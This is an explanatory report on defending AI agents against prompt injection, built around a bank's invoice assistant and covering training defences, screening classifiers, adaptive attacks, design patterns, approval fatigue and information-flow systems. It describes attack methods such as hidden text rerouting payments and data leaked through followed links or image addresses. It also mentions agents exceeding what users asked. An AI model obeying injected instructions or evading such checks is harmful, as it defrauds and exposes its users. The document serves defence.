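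SecAlign adds preference training on pairs of answers to an input that contains an injected instruction. One answer performs the user's task and the other follows the injected instruction. Training makes the first more likely relative to the second, so the model learns which answer to avoid as well as which to give.

LTBD, which Zhao and colleagues published in October 2026, gets similar results without changing the model. It adds four delimiters to mark the beginning and end of the trusted instruction and of the untrusted data. A model represents each token, or small unit of text, as a list of numbers called an embedding. LTBD trains only the embeddings of the four delimiters.

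To build the training data, the researchers run the original model on a clean input and keep its answer as y⁺. They then add an injection, run the model again and keep the new answer as y⁻. The training minimises a sum of two terms. The first falls as y⁺ becomes more likely, which preserves ordinary behaviour. The second applies only to attacked inputs and is

−log σ[β(log p(y⁺) − log p(y⁻))],

where p is the probability the model gives an answer, σ is a function that squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1, and β sets how sharply the term responds. It shrinks as the good answer becomes more likely than the hijacked one.

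On AlpacaFarm, a set of general tasks with added injections, the attack success rate was zero on all four models, compared with 55% to 94% without a defence. On CyberSecEval 2, the rate ranged from 2% to 13%. The position of the delimiters accounts for much of the effect. In a version without the preference term, moving all four delimiters to the start of the input raised the rate on one model from 0.5% to 23%.

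Zhao and colleagues also tested attacks that forged the delimiters, and these succeeded at most 0.48% of the time. But the training data included the same five kinds of forgery, so the result is weak evidence of how the defense would handle an attacker who tries something new. A bank that uses a hosted model would need the provider to build in LTBD, because the bank can send the model text but not new embeddings.

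### Screening text with a second model

A screening classifier first checks the supplier's email for injections, and the bank's software blocks the email if the classifier flags it. Developers usually build the classifier by training a small language model on a mixture of harmless prompts and known attacks. Copty and colleagues describe a variant, DataFilter, that compares the email with the user's instruction and removes only the parts that look injected.

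False alarms limit how strict a screen can be. If a screen wrongly stops 1% of legitimate emails, a bank that receives 10,000 of them from suppliers each week has 100 false alarms to check by hand, and a clerk who releases harmless emails all week may release a forged one too. Invoices are harder to screen because many legitimate ones request payment. PIGuard is a classifier designed to avoid such mistakes, and it was published with a set of harmless prompts that contain words typical of attacks.

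Two other screens look for an injection's effect on the model. DataSentinel asks a model to repeat a secret phrase while ignoring the incoming text, and rejects the text if the model fails. MELON runs the agent twice, replacing the user's request with a harmless one the second time. It raises an alarm if the same tool call appears in both runs, because the user's request can't have caused a call that the agent also makes without it.

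Narisetty and colleagues note that an injection can succeed against a screening model. The model may also miss a falsehood written as an ordinary fact, as the detectors did in Dash and colleagues' tests.

### How twelve defences fared against adaptive attacks

Nasr and colleagues, several of whom work at OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, tested twelve published defences against adaptive attacks. Most of the original papers had reported attack success rates near zero. The researchers tested each defence alone, using its developers' own tests and some additional ones. They chose the type of attack that seemed most likely to work and let it adapt over many rounds with ample computing power. They also ran an online competition with more than 500 human participants.

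Ten of the defences mainly address prompt injection:

| Defence | Method | Success of adaptive attacks |
|---|---|---|
| Spotlighting | Marks text by source | Above 95% |
| Prompt sandwiching | Repeats the user's request | Above 95% |
| StruQ | Trains on separate channels | Every case tested |
| MetaSecAlign | Trains on preferences | 96% |
| Protect AI, PromptGuard and Model Armor | Screen the text | Above 90% for each |
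| PIGuard | Screens the text | 71% |
| Data Sentinel | Tests for a secret phrase | Every case tested |
| MELON | Compares two runs | 76%, or 95% with full knowledge of the defence |

The other two, RPO and Circuit Breakers, mainly address jailbreaks, in which users try to get forbidden content out of a model. Attacks succeeded 98% of the time against RPO and 100% of the time against Circuit Breakers. The rates come from different tests, so they can't be used to rank the defences. Against MetaSecAlign, AgentDojo's fixed attacks succeeded 2% of the time, while adaptive attacks on the same tasks succeeded 96% of the time.

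The human competition suggests that attackers can succeed without such resources, which few criminals may have. On a selected group of scenarios, the participants collectively succeeded in every one, often with limited feedback, while the automated search succeeded in 69%. By contrast, when the researchers attacked the classifiers, their software could see each classifier's confidence score, which a fraudster emailing a bank would not normally see.

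The newer defense LTBD may be stronger than StruQ, but its developers' tests can't show that. In Zhao and colleagues' own comparison, the fully trained version of StruQ also had an attack success rate of zero on AlpacaFarm on all four models, yet Nasr and colleagues broke StruQ in every case they tested. Narisetty and colleagues report another study in which adaptive attacks on SecAlign scored 0.88 on one test and 0.46 on another, far above the values SecAlign's developers had published.

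Nasr and colleagues argue that training against a fixed collection of attacks fails, and that in image recognition the only training that gave meaningful robustness created new attacks as it went along. IH-Challenge also creates new attacks during training, so it has a better chance of working than the methods they broke. Even so, when Guo and colleagues trained an attacking model against their own finished model, the attacker's success rate rose steadily.

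### What repeated attempts reveal

Attacks on Claude Opus 4.5 succeeded in 4.7% of cases after one attempt, 33.6% after ten and 63.0% after a hundred, apparently in a benchmark from the security firm Gray Swan. Narisetty and colleagues attribute these rates to coding tasks, but The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* attributes them to the Gray Swan benchmark. Anthropic's system card, which reports the model's safety tests, describes a Gray Swan benchmark for tool use that counts successes after the same numbers of attempts. In the card's separate coding test, with the model reasoning at length, attacks succeeded in 0.3% of cases after one attempt and 10.0% after 200.

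Tool use is closer to what the invoice assistant does, so the correction makes the figures more relevant to the bank. The test was deliberately severe, since Gray Swan chose attacks that had already worked on several models. The results may also include attacks typed directly to the model as well as injections in outside content.

If each attempt had the same independent chance p of success, the chance of at least one success in k attempts would be

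1 − (1 − p)ᵏ.

With p = 0.047, this gives 38% for ten attempts and 99% for a hundred. The measured rate was fairly close after ten attempts (33.6%) but far lower after a hundred (63.0%), so the attempts can't have been both independent and equally likely to succeed.

The most likely explanation is that some cases are much easier to attack than others. If each attempt succeeded 7.5% of the time in 63% of cases and never in the other 37%, the expected success rates would be 4.7%, 34% and 63%, almost exactly the measured ones. Real cases surely do not divide so neatly, and attempts may also overlap, since an attack that resembles a failed one will probably fail too. Anthropic expects that determined attackers with time to refine their methods would succeed in more than 63% of cases.

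A deployer therefore can't infer its own risk from an average rate. An assistant among the resistant cases may withstand thousands of attempts, while one among the vulnerable cases would probably fail within a few dozen. The deployer would have to attack its own assistant repeatedly to find out which kind it is.

The 2026 figures are much lower. Anthropic's July 2026 system card for Claude Opus 5 reports that attackers succeeded in 0.2% of cases after one attempt and 2.0% after 15 on a newer Gray Swan benchmark of indirect injections. After 15 attempts, the rate was 16.5% for Meta's Muse Spark, the best-performing model from another company, and 20.0% for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. This benchmark differs from the one used for Opus 4.5, so the fall from 63.0% to 2.0% does not measure the improvement.

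Anthropic also tested Opus 5 in three working environments. The table gives the results with the model reasoning before it acts.

| Environment | Attempts per scenario | Share of attempts that succeeded | Scenarios with any success | The same, with added safeguards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coding | 200 | 0.56% | 13 of 40 | 4 of 40 |
| Operating a computer | 200 | 0.54% | 1 of 14 | 1 of 14 |
| Web browsing | 10 | 3.70% | 11 of 129 | 0 of 129 |

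About 15 of the 2,800 attempts in the computer test succeeded, all in the same scenario. The attacker got through about 7.5% of the time in that scenario and never in the other 13.

According to the card, these tests favour the attacker, who can practise on the test scenarios and try many times. A real attacker doesn't know the system and risks detection with each attempt. The coding test favours the attacker less because its attacker had practised on earlier models, and one who practised on Opus 5 itself might do better. A good result in one environment is also weak evidence of a good result in another. Without added safeguards, 0.45% of attempts against Claude Mythos 5, another Anthropic model, succeeded in coding, compared with 29.7% in browsing.

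### What a lower rate is worth

Companies that train models this way can reply that an imperfect defence can still prevent harm. If fraudsters send a bank 1,000 forged emails a year, lowering the success rate from 5% to 0.5% would prevent about 45 fraudulent payments. Many attackers will also give up or look for an easier target. Boris Cherny of Anthropic called Opus 5 "our least prompt injectable model yet" and was more excited by that than by its other test scores (quoted in Willison, 2026).

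Guo and colleagues offer some evidence that training slows human attackers. They paid 127 people to attack GPT-5-Mini, usually offering a $510 bounty for each combination of model and task type, split among those who succeeded. The attackers succeeded in 36.2% of tasks against the original model and 11.7% against the trained one, even though they made more attempts per task against the trained model. When a second copy of the trained model checked the answers, the success rate fell to 7.1%. The tasks were of the same types as those used in training, so the trained model might have done worse on less familiar ones.

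Training is also only one layer of defense. PYMNTS's *Anthropic Pushes Back as Hackers Press AI Weak Spots* reports that Microsoft combines spotlighting with hardened system prompts and a screening service. Anthropic's strongest safeguards for browsing check both incoming text and outgoing tool calls, so an attack has to get past both checks. With these safeguards on, no attack succeeded in the 129 browsing scenarios. Anthropic reports that in an earlier browser test of Opus 4.5, improved safeguards cut the attack success rate from 8.0% to 1.4% of attempts.

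Layers of defence help most when they fail for different reasons. Nasr and colleagues got past several detectors used together, though they still recommend detectors as a limited defence against unsophisticated attacks. Guo and colleagues found that most extra safeguards added little once the model was well trained, and some made it worse. However, the second copy did slow an attacker that kept adapting.

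The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection* overstates the evidence. If the 129 scenarios were a random sample of real ones, zero successful attacks would still be consistent, at 95% confidence, with attacks succeeding in up to about 2.3% of scenarios. The tests also used Anthropic's own product with its strongest safeguards, so a bank that calls the model from its own software shouldn't assume it gets the same protection.

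OpenAI said in December 2025 that prompt injection is "unlikely to ever be fully 'solved'", as Narisetty and colleagues quote it. Anthropic presented its Opus 4.5 results as progress and did not claim a solution. Both companies can still consider the training worthwhile. An attack success rate of 0.2% may be acceptable for an assistant that drafts replies for a clerk to read, but it leaves a bank exposed to persistent attackers if the assistant can send any sum to any account.

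Even perfect training of this kind would not stop the assistant from copying a false account number from an altered invoice, because the number is not an instruction. Some defences go further and suppress outside content. Wang and colleagues found that many of these look effective in existing tests but do poorly on tasks where the agent has to rely on that content.

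## How can a system be arranged so that an injected instruction can do little harm?

A designer can assume that some injections will fool the model and build the system so that a fooled model can do little damage. *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections* (Beurer-Kellner, Buesser and colleagues, 2025) starts from the principle that once an agent has read untrusted input, it must be "impossible" for that input to trigger a consequential action, meaning one that harms the system or its surroundings. At a minimum, the agent must then have no tool that could break integrity or confidentiality. Its output must also not cause harm later, for example through a link that leaks data.

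Following this principle makes agents less general. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues doubt that general-purpose agents built on current models can offer reliable guarantees, so they look for narrower agents that can still do useful work. Willison (2025), in a post with the same title as their paper, advises designers to assume that anyone who gets text into the context controls everything the model does next, including its tool calls.

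### The three-property rule and the Rule of Two

Willison (2025), in *The lethal trifecta for AI agents*, warns against combining three properties in one agent: access to private data, exposure to untrusted content, and a way to send data out. An attacker can use the untrusted content to instruct such an agent to fetch private data and send it to them, as happened in EchoLeak. Removing any one of the properties prevents the theft. Willison does not accept even a filter that stops 95% of attacks as a substitute, because attackers will look for the ones it misses.

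Most useful agents need private data and outside content, so Willison considers the ability to send data out the easiest property to remove. Several cases he has collected show that designers often leave this ability in place by mistake. Claude Cowork, Anthropic's agent for office work, could send data only to approved sites, but these included Anthropic's own servers, so an injection could upload a user's files to the attacker's Anthropic account. Microsoft's Copilot Cowork could email its own user without approval, and opening the email could load an outside image and leak data through the image's address. Salesforce's approved list for its Agentforce product still contained an expired domain. According to O'Reilly, the researchers who found it registered it for about five dollars.

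Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025) covers more kinds of harm. Within one session, an agent should have at most two of these properties:

- **A:** it can process untrustworthy inputs.
- **B:** it can access sensitive systems or private data.
- **C:** it can change state or communicate externally.

Changing state includes deleting a file or making a payment. If an agent needs all three properties in one session, a person must approve its actions or another reliable check must validate them. Meta also lets an agent switch between pairs during a session. For example, it might browse the web first, then lose its ability to communicate before it opens internal systems.

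Both rules count untrusted input, but Willison's other two properties concern only data theft. Suppose the bank removes the invoice assistant's email and web tools and leaves only the payment tool. The assistant now passes Willison's test because it can't send data to an attacker, but a forged email could still get it to pay a fraudster. It still has all three of Meta's properties, so Meta's rule requires supervision. Willison (2025), in *New prompt injection papers*, acknowledged this gap in his rule and welcomed Meta's version.

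Meta's original diagram for the Rule of Two labelled every pair of properties "Safe" (Conffab, *Agents Rule of Two*, 2025). Willison objected on Hacker News (simonw, 2025) that untrusted input and the ability to change state can do harm together without any private data. For example, an agent that reads public comments and edits a company's website has no secrets to leak, but a commenter might get it to publish a false announcement. Designers could count the website as a sensitive system under property B, which covers access to sensitive systems or private data, but then B would cover almost anything worth changing. Meta's researchers accepted the objection and revised the diagram.

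The other pairs also have weaknesses. An agent with A and B can only read and answer, but an email could make it give the clerk false information. Meta treats this outcome as less serious and outside the rule. The safety of an agent with B and C depends on the designer knowing which inputs are trustworthy, and a fraudster with access to a supplier's mailbox looks like a trusted sender. Neither rule covers harm an agent does by mistake when no attacker is involved.

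### Six patterns for a narrower agent

Beurer-Kellner and colleagues describe six patterns that apply their principle to varying degrees.

| Pattern | What the model may read | What it may do | What is lost | What attack remains |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Action selector | The user's request, but no results | Choose from a fixed list of actions | Any task that requires reading the results | A hostile request can trigger the wrong action on the list |
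| Plan-then-execute | The request before planning, and tool results afterwards | Make only the planned tool calls | Changes of plan in response to what it reads | Outside text can alter the values in a planned call |
| Map-reduce | One outside document for each isolated copy of the model | Return a restricted answer, such as yes or no | Tasks that depend on several documents at once | A document can get itself misclassified |
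| Dual model | The request for the planning model, and outside text for the reading model | The planner calls tools, and the reader only returns text | Plans that depend on what the text says | Outside text can corrupt the value that the reader returns |
| Code-then-execute | The request before it writes a program, while other models read outside text | Call tools through the program | Tasks that no program can set out in advance | Outside text can corrupt the data the program handles |
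| Context minimisation | The request at first, then only the results | Answer from the results | Answers that depend on the request's exact wording | An injection in the results still reaches the model |

An action selector uses the model to translate a user's request into an action from a preset list. For example, when a furniture shop's customer asks in her own words how to change her password, the model chooses "show the password settings". The model never sees outside text, so that text can't influence it. But developers have to think of every useful action beforehand, and the system will turn away reasonable requests that they missed.

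In the paper's example of plan-then-execute, a user asks an assistant to send today's schedule to her boss. Before opening the calendar, the assistant commits to two calls, one to read it and one to email the boss. A hostile calendar entry could change the body of the email, but it couldn't add a recipient or another action. This protection is weaker when the planned tools are flexible. If the plan is only to search for files and move them, an injected instruction could still make the assistant put sensitive files on a public network drive.

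Map-reduce limits how much harm one hostile document can do. For example, to collect the month's invoices, the system gives each file to a separate copy of the model, which can only answer whether the file is an invoice. The system then sends the files marked yes to the accounts department. At worst, a hostile file is wrongly marked as an invoice, and its author could achieve as much by sending a real one.

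The dual-model pattern, which Willison proposed in 2023, handles more varied tasks. A privileged model plans and calls tools but never reads untrusted text. A quarantined model reads that text but has no tools. An ordinary program, the orchestrator, passes data between them. If the task is to email a contact named in an outside document, they might proceed as follows:

1. The privileged model asks for the contact's email address.
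2. The quarantined model reads the document and returns an address.
3. The orchestrator stores the address under a label such as VAR1 and shows the privileged model only the label.
4. The privileged model calls the email tool with VAR1 as the recipient, and the orchestrator inserts the real address as it makes the call.

None of the document's words reach the privileged model, so the document can't give it instructions. The document can still supply a false address, which the privileged model can't detect.

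Some designs relax this rule and let the privileged model see short answers in a strict format. The paper suggests that a coding agent could see function names from outside code if no name exceeds 30 characters. Willison doubts that this is safe and offers `run_rm_dash_rf_for_compliance` as a possible attack, since it fits the limit and alludes to a command that deletes files.

Code-then-execute extends the dual-model idea by having the privileged model write a complete program that calls the tools and passes outside text to models that have no tools. Software can then analyse where each piece of data goes, as Google DeepMind's CaMeL does using labels. Context minimisation guards mainly against instructions from the user. If a customer asks a car dealer's chatbot for a quote and adds an instruction to give a large discount, the model turns the request into a database search, and the software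 removes the customer's message before the model writes its answer.

### The invoice assistant under two patterns

Suppose the clerk asks the invoice assistant to clear the morning's supplier emails and reply to each supplier. Under plan-then-execute, the model writes its plan before it opens any email: read the emails, list the invoices to pay, pay those that match the ledger, send the replies and write the clerk a summary. Under the dual-model pattern, the privileged model makes a similar plan, but a fresh copy of the quarantined model reads each email and returns an invoice number. The orchestrator checks that the number belongs to an open invoice from that supplier.

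Neither pattern alone stops a genuine invoice from being paid to a false account number. With plan-then-execute, the model could copy the false number into a payment that its plan allows. With two models, the quarantined model could extract the number and the orchestrator would insert it without exposing it to the privileged model. Both patterns therefore need a payment tool that accepts only an invoice number and fills in the rest from the bank's own records. The table assumes that the bank has made this change.

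| Situation | Plan-then-execute | Dual model |
|---|---|---|
| An ordinary invoice arrives | Pays it | Pays it |
| A second email withdraws an earlier invoice | Can connect the two emails and leave the invoice unpaid | Pays it, unless the developers planned for withdrawals |
| A supplier asks about a past payment | Can answer from the ledger in its reply | Passes the question to the clerk |
| Hidden text supplies a new account | Pays the account on file | Pays the account on file |
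| Hidden text asks what other suppliers charge | May reveal it in the planned reply | Cannot reveal it, because the model writing the reply has not seen it |
| Hidden text says to ignore all other invoices | May leave them unpaid | Can affect only its own invoice |

Plan-then-execute is more useful but less safe than the dual-model version because one model sees all the emails and the ledger together. A bank would do better with the dual-model version, since it would mostly lose convenience and the clerk can handle the unusual emails herself.

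A forged email could still deceive the clerk. If the assistant reports that a supplier has changed banks, she may update the account on file, and the next payment would go to the fraudster. Under either pattern, the bank still has to phone the supplier to confirm a change of account.

### When a person can judge an action

Meta's rule relies on human approval when an agent needs all three properties, so its value depends on how well people judge what they approve. They judge best when they can see what an action will do and know something about it independently of the model. A clerk who ordered £8,000 of office chairs can judge a payment for them if the screen shows the supplier, the amount and the account. OpenAI's *Agent security in the enterprise* (2026) recommends showing approvers the proposed effect, the resource it affects and the destination, not just the name of a familiar service.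 Ordinary software should fill in these details, because a model following an injected instruction could describe a fraudulent payment as routine.

User approval works less well when an action's effect is hard to see. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues point out that many computer commands mean little to a non-expert and that attackers can probably make harmful ones look innocent. Even a user who reads every email before the assistant sends it could miss stolen data hidden in invisible characters.

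Frequent permission requests also make people less vigilant. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users of its coding agent approve 97% of requests. Most of those requests are probably harmless, so the figure doesn't prove carelessness. Stronger evidence comes from an experiment in which a research vendor gave 1,053 paid testers coding work and replaced one permission request in each session with a clearly dangerous command. Only 13.6% of the testers refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more requests. Auto mode, an automated reviewer that Anthropic sells as part of the product, blocked 89% of the same commands.

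Anthropic has an interest in this result. The testers were also not working on their own code, so they had less reason to be careful. A clerk who approves five payments a day with her employer's money might do much better, but the decline within sessions suggests she would do worse if she had to approve two hundred. Some people stop reviewing altogether, and a quarter of interactive Claude Code sessions start with permission checks switched off.

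A bank can have its assistant ask for approval less often and about larger decisions. Claude Code users reject 39% of the plans the agent presents for approval, compared with 3% of individual requests. They may read plans more carefully, though they may also reject plans for reasons unrelated to safety. In O'Reilly's example policy for a purchasing agent, software rejects any invoice above $50,000 and asks a person about any other invoice above $10,000. A fraudster who learns the approval threshold can stay below it, so the bank would also need to limit the total the assistant can pay without approval.

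The amount spent shouldn't be the only test. OpenAI describes an invoice agent that tries to renew a subscription to document-signing software that is about to lapse, so that invoice processing can continue. The vendor and price may both be within the limits, but renewing means signing a new contract, which nobody asked the agent to do.

### What providers have built

Google's design for agents in its Chrome browser, described in *Architecting Security for Agentic Capabilities in Chrome* (Parker, 2025), borrows from the dual-model pattern but changes the roles. The model that plans also reads web pages, so an injection can reach it. A separate model, the User Alignment Critic, reviews each proposed action and can veto it if it does not serve the user's goal. The critic receives only a description of the action, without any unfiltered web content, which makes it hard to attack directly. However,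 it may still approve a harmful action that looks like part of the task.

Chrome also restricts which websites the agent can use for a task. The full design has one set of sites that the agent may only read and another where it may also click and type, but Google's first version tracked only the second set. The agent asks the user before visiting banking or medical sites or signing in with a saved password, and it tries to ask before making a purchase or sending a message. Parker gives no attack success rates for these controls.

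OpenAI has concentrated on stopping data from leaving. In June 2026, it began rolling out Lockdown Mode for ChatGPT, which limits the network requests that could carry data to an attacker. OpenAI warns on its help page, as quoted by Willison, that injections can still reach the model and make its answers less accurate. Dane Stuckey, OpenAI's security chief, recommends the mode for people at elevated risk rather than for everyone, because it removes some features. Willison likes the mode because it uses fixed rules that no injection can override, but he infers that ChatGPT's ordinary settings lack robust protection against a determined attacker.

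Anthropic used a fixed rule of this kind in its Claude chat assistant, but a researcher, Ayush Paul, found a way around it. Claude could open only web addresses that the user had typed, that a search had returned, or that were linked from a page it had already opened. An injection could not make Claude add private data to an address and visit it, but it could make Claude reveal data through the links it followed. Paul built a site with a link for each letter and told Claude to spell out the user's name by following them. He obtained the user's name, home city and employer. Anthropic then stopped Claude from following such links.

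For Claude Code, Anthropic relies more on models, and *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes two checks. One scans outside content and adds a warning if the content looks like an injection. The other, a classifier, reviews most of the riskier actions before they run. It receives the user's messages and the agent's tool calls but not the tool results or the agent's explanations, so injected text can't reach it directly and the agent's explanations can't influence it. In early tests, the classifier blocked 0.4% of harmless actions and missed 17% of 52 real cases in which the agent had gone beyond what the user wanted.

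Auto mode became the default for new sessions on most Claude Code plans in August 2026. Anthropic commissioned a firm called Trajectory Labs to test it on 72 injection scenarios, with ten attempts at each.

| System | Success rate with an automated reviewer | Success rate without one |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Code with Anthropic's latest models | 0% | 0.09% on average |
| OpenAI's Codex with GPT-5.6 Sol | 5.83% | 19.03% |

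The Claude models resisted nearly every attack even without auto mode, so the test is weak evidence of what auto mode adds. The Codex figures are more informative on that point, because Codex's reviewer stopped about two-thirds of the attacks that would otherwise have succeeded. Trajectory Labs had optimised the attacks against an older Claude model, and an attacker who adapted them to auto mode might do better. In a separate exercise, Apollo Research, a UK safety company, inserted synthetic attacks into records of real coding sessions. The classifier missed 12% of them at first and 7% after Anthropic improved it.

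Willison accepts that auto mode is better than asking people to approve every step, but he wants more independent confirmation of the injection results. He describes an attack that he thinks no version of auto mode could catch. A software package's instructions tell the agent to run a second package before testing the code, supposedly to download files, and that package steals the user's data. The command looks like an ordinary part of the job, so he prefers to run agents where they can't reach data or tools that could do harm. Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to production systems.

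## How can software outside the model enforce the boundary?

Claude Code's auto mode uses a second model to judge risky actions, and that model sometimes makes mistakes. A bank can instead have ordinary software compare each action with fixed rules, so the wording of an email can't influence the check. Three research systems from 2025, CaMeL, FIDES and Progent, take this approach and build on ideas from the 1970s.

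### The older ideas

In 1977, Kenneth Biba described a way to protect data from improper changes by giving every program and piece of data an integrity level. Narisetty and colleagues apply two of his rules to AI agents. A program that reads data below its own level drops to that data's level, and a program may not write to anything above its level. The invoice assistant starts at a high level because it has read only the developers' rules and the clerk's request. Once it opens a supplier's email, it drops to a low level and may no longer start payments, since a payment changes the bank's high-integrity accounts. Only endorsement, such as a check against a verified register, can raise data to the high level.

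Something has to enforce such rules, and James Anderson had already described it in 1972. A reference monitor is a small program outside the model that checks every action against a policy before it takes effect. Anderson set three requirements:

- The monitor checks every action, with no way around it.
- The programs it supervises can't tamper with it.
- It is small enough for people to verify that it works.

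The bank's monitor might be a short program between the assistant and the payment tool. It would fail the first requirement if the assistant could also pay suppliers through the bank's website. A language model used as the monitor would fail the third requirement, because nobody can verify how it will respond to every possible email.

Biba's first rule is too blunt for most assistants, since one email restricts everything the assistant does afterwards. Information-flow control, which Dorothy Denning formalised in 1976, can label individual values instead. Costa, Köpf and colleagues (2025), in *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control*, mark each value as trusted (T) or untrusted (U). When software computes a value from several others, the new value takes the most restrictive of their labels. With ⊔ standing for this operation, called a join,

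T ⊔ T = T, T ⊔ U = U and U ⊔ U = U.

If the assistant adds a delivery fee from an email to an amount from the bank's ledger, the total is untrusted, because the email's author could have changed it.

Labels can also protect confidentiality by listing who may read a value. When software combines two values, only people on both lists may read the result. Suppose the clerk and a supplier called Acme may read an email, while the clerk and the finance director may read the ledger. Only the clerk may read a summary of both, so the software would stop the assistant from sending it to Acme.

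Costa and colleagues turn these labels into two rules for tool calls. A consequential call, such as a payment, may go ahead only if the choice of tool and every value passed to it are trusted. A call that sends data out may go ahead only if every recipient is allowed to read that data. The second rule alone would not stop an injection from making the assistant send emails, but it would limit what those emails could reveal.

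### CaMeL and the Acme invoice

*Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy* (2026) notes that Google DeepMind's CaMeL and Microsoft's FIDES both implement the dual-model pattern. In this pattern, one model plans and another, which has no tools, reads outside text. Garby, Gordon and Sands (2026) explain in *AI Agents, Conversations, and Information Flow* that CaMeL's planning model writes a program to carry out the user's request. A special interpreter runs the program and records where each value came from and who may read it. Before each tool call, the interpreter checks these records against the policy for that tool.

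Suppose the altered invoice for £8,000 of office chairs, with the fraudster's account number on it, is from Acme. The clerk types "pay the Acme invoice". A planning model might turn this request into the following program:

```
email   = find_email(sender="Acme", subject="invoice")
number  = read(email, "invoice number")
amount  = ledger_amount(supplier="Acme", invoice=number)
account = read(email, "account number")
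pay(account, amount)
```

The function `read` passes the email to the model without tools and returns its answer. The table shows how the labels develop.

| Line | Result | Label | Reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | The altered invoice | Untrusted | Someone outside the bank wrote it |
| 2 | Invoice number 4417 | Untrusted | It comes from the email |
| 3 | £8,000 | Untrusted | The bank wrote the ledger, but the email determined which entry to look up |
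| 4 | The fraudster's account number | Untrusted | It comes from the email |
| 5 | A proposed payment | The call is trusted, but both its values are untrusted | The clerk's request led to the call, and the email supplied the values |

If the email also contained hidden text asking for a copy of the ledger, the program would not send one, because it has no line that sends the ledger anywhere and the planning model never received the email. Fixing the plan in advance is therefore enough to stop injected text from adding a new task.

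It doesn't stop the false account number. The clerk's own plan already includes a payment to whatever account line 4 returns, so the fraudster doesn't need to add a step. A policy that checked only whether the clerk had asked for a payment would let the money go to the fraudster.

The strictest policy would require trusted values as well as a trusted call. It would refuse this payment but also every genuine one, since honest suppliers send their account numbers by email too. The bank needs a more specific policy for each value. It could endorse the invoice number if it matches an open invoice from Acme. The amount would then become trusted too, and at worst the fraudster could choose which of its real debts to Acme the bank pays first.

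The policy could check the account number in the email against a verified register of suppliers. It would endorse the number if the two matched and otherwise stop the payment until someone had phoned Acme. Replacing line 4 with a lookup of Acme's account in the register would be simpler. The clerk supplies the supplier's name and the bank's own records supply the account, so the result is trusted and the number on the invoice never reaches the payment tool.

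### How FIDES hides text from the planner

The planning model in FIDES makes one tool call at a time, like an ordinary agent, rather than writing a whole program first. When a tool returns an email, software labels each field as trusted or untrusted. The planner can read the trusted fields, but the software replaces each untrusted one with a variable name, which the planner can pass to other tools, as in the dual-model pattern.

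The planner can also send the variable to an isolated model with a question, such as "What is the invoice number?" The answer goes into a new variable, which is also untrusted. If the planner needs to read the text itself, it can open the variable, but the planner's context then becomes untrusted, and the software blocks later calls that require a trusted context.

These variables let the bank set different rules for different parts of a call. Costa and colleagues describe a messaging tool that requires a trusted recipient but accepts an untrusted message. The bank could likewise require a trusted account for each payment but accept an untrusted payment reference. But FIDES does not require this by default, and Costa and colleagues say the policies in their own tests don't check the values passed to tools. Under such policies, the planner could pass the false account number to the payment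 tool in a variable.

FIDES can also limit the isolated model to answering yes or no, for tasks where the next step depends on outside text. If the bank's planner asks whether Acme's email withdraws the invoice, the fraudster can change the answer but can't use it to pass on an instruction. The planner can therefore read the answer, and a policy may let that answer influence a payment because one bit gives an attacker so little control. Costa and colleagues left this feature out of their tests because most of the tasks did not need it.

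### How Progent checks tool calls

*Progent* (Shi, He and colleagues, 2025) places a check between the agent and its tools, with rules about which tools the agent may call and with what values. It doesn't track where data came from. A rule might allow the payment tool if the amount is at most £8,000 and the account is the one on file for Acme. Rules that forbid calls take priority over rules that allow them, and Progent blocks any call that no rule allows. When it blocks a call, it tells the agent why, so that the agent can try another way to finish the task.

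Writing rules for every possible request would be impractical, so a language model writes them from the user's request and the list of tools. The agent may then learn something that calls for different rules. For example, a user might ask the agent to carry out a to-do list in an email, and only the list reveals that the agent needs to post a message on Slack. Progent handles such changes in steps:

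1. A model decides whether the latest tool call might justify new rules. It sees the user's request and the call but not the result, which could contain an injection.
2. If so, a model reads the result and proposes a new set of rules.
3. A solver, a program that reasons about logical formulas, checks whether the new rules would allow any call that the old ones blocked.
4. Progent applies the new rules automatically if they allow nothing extra. Otherwise, they need approval from a person or from a setting the user has chosen.

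If A(P) is the set of calls that the rules P allow, Progent applies new rules P′ without approval only when

A(P′) ⊆ A(P).

An injection can therefore fool the model that writes the rules without giving the agent any new permissions, unless someone approves the change.

This condition doesn't prevent the Acme fraud. Suppose the first rules allow a payment to any account, because the clerk's request didn't name one. After reading the altered invoice, the model might limit payments to the account printed on it. The new rules would allow fewer calls than the old ones, so Progent would apply them without approval, and the assistant could then pay only the fraudster's account.

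The bank could prevent this with what Shi and colleagues call a generic policy, a set of fixed, human-written rules that apply to every task. If a generic policy forbids payments to accounts outside the supplier register, no task-specific rule can override it. The payment could still go to the wrong registered supplier unless the bank also checked that the account belonged to Acme.

Progent can run as a proxy, so a deployer doesn't have to change the agent's code. But in that mode it can't supervise built-in tools that bypass the proxy, and it fails Anderson's first requirement for those tools.

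### What the three systems achieved in tests

Researchers have tested all three systems on AgentDojo, which has 97 ordinary tasks in four simulated settings: an office workspace, travel booking, banking and Slack. They pair these with attack tasks, hiding the attacker's instructions in the text that tools return. Software then checks whether the agent completed the user's task and whether it completed the attacker's. The table gives the main results, but readers can't use it to rank the systems because the three tests used different models and set-ups.

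| System | Model | Successful attacks | Tasks completed |
|---|---|---|---|
| CaMeL | o3 | None of the kinds it is meant to stop | 77%, against 84% without a defence |
| FIDES | GPT-4o | None, against 152 without a defence | 50%, against 84% without a defence |
| Progent | GPT-4o | 1.0%, against 39.9% without a defence | About the same as without a defence |

Narisetty and colleagues quote the CaMeL figures from its developers. They also report that CaMeL used 2.82 times as many input tokens and 2.73 times as many output tokens as an undefended agent. That may be acceptable overhead for a bank handling a few hundred invoices a day, but less so for a free chatbot. The average also doesn't show how results vary between settings. Garby and colleagues found that CaMeL completed half as many banking tasks with its policy checks on as with them off.

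The FIDES percentages are simple averages across the four settings, measured without attacks. An ordinary agent under the same policies, but without hidden variables, completed 42% of tasks, so the variables recovered about eight percentage points. In banking, task completion fell from 98.8% with the undefended agent to 52.5% with FIDES. With o1, a more capable model that used the variables more reliably, FIDES's average lead over the ordinary agent grew from eight points to 16.

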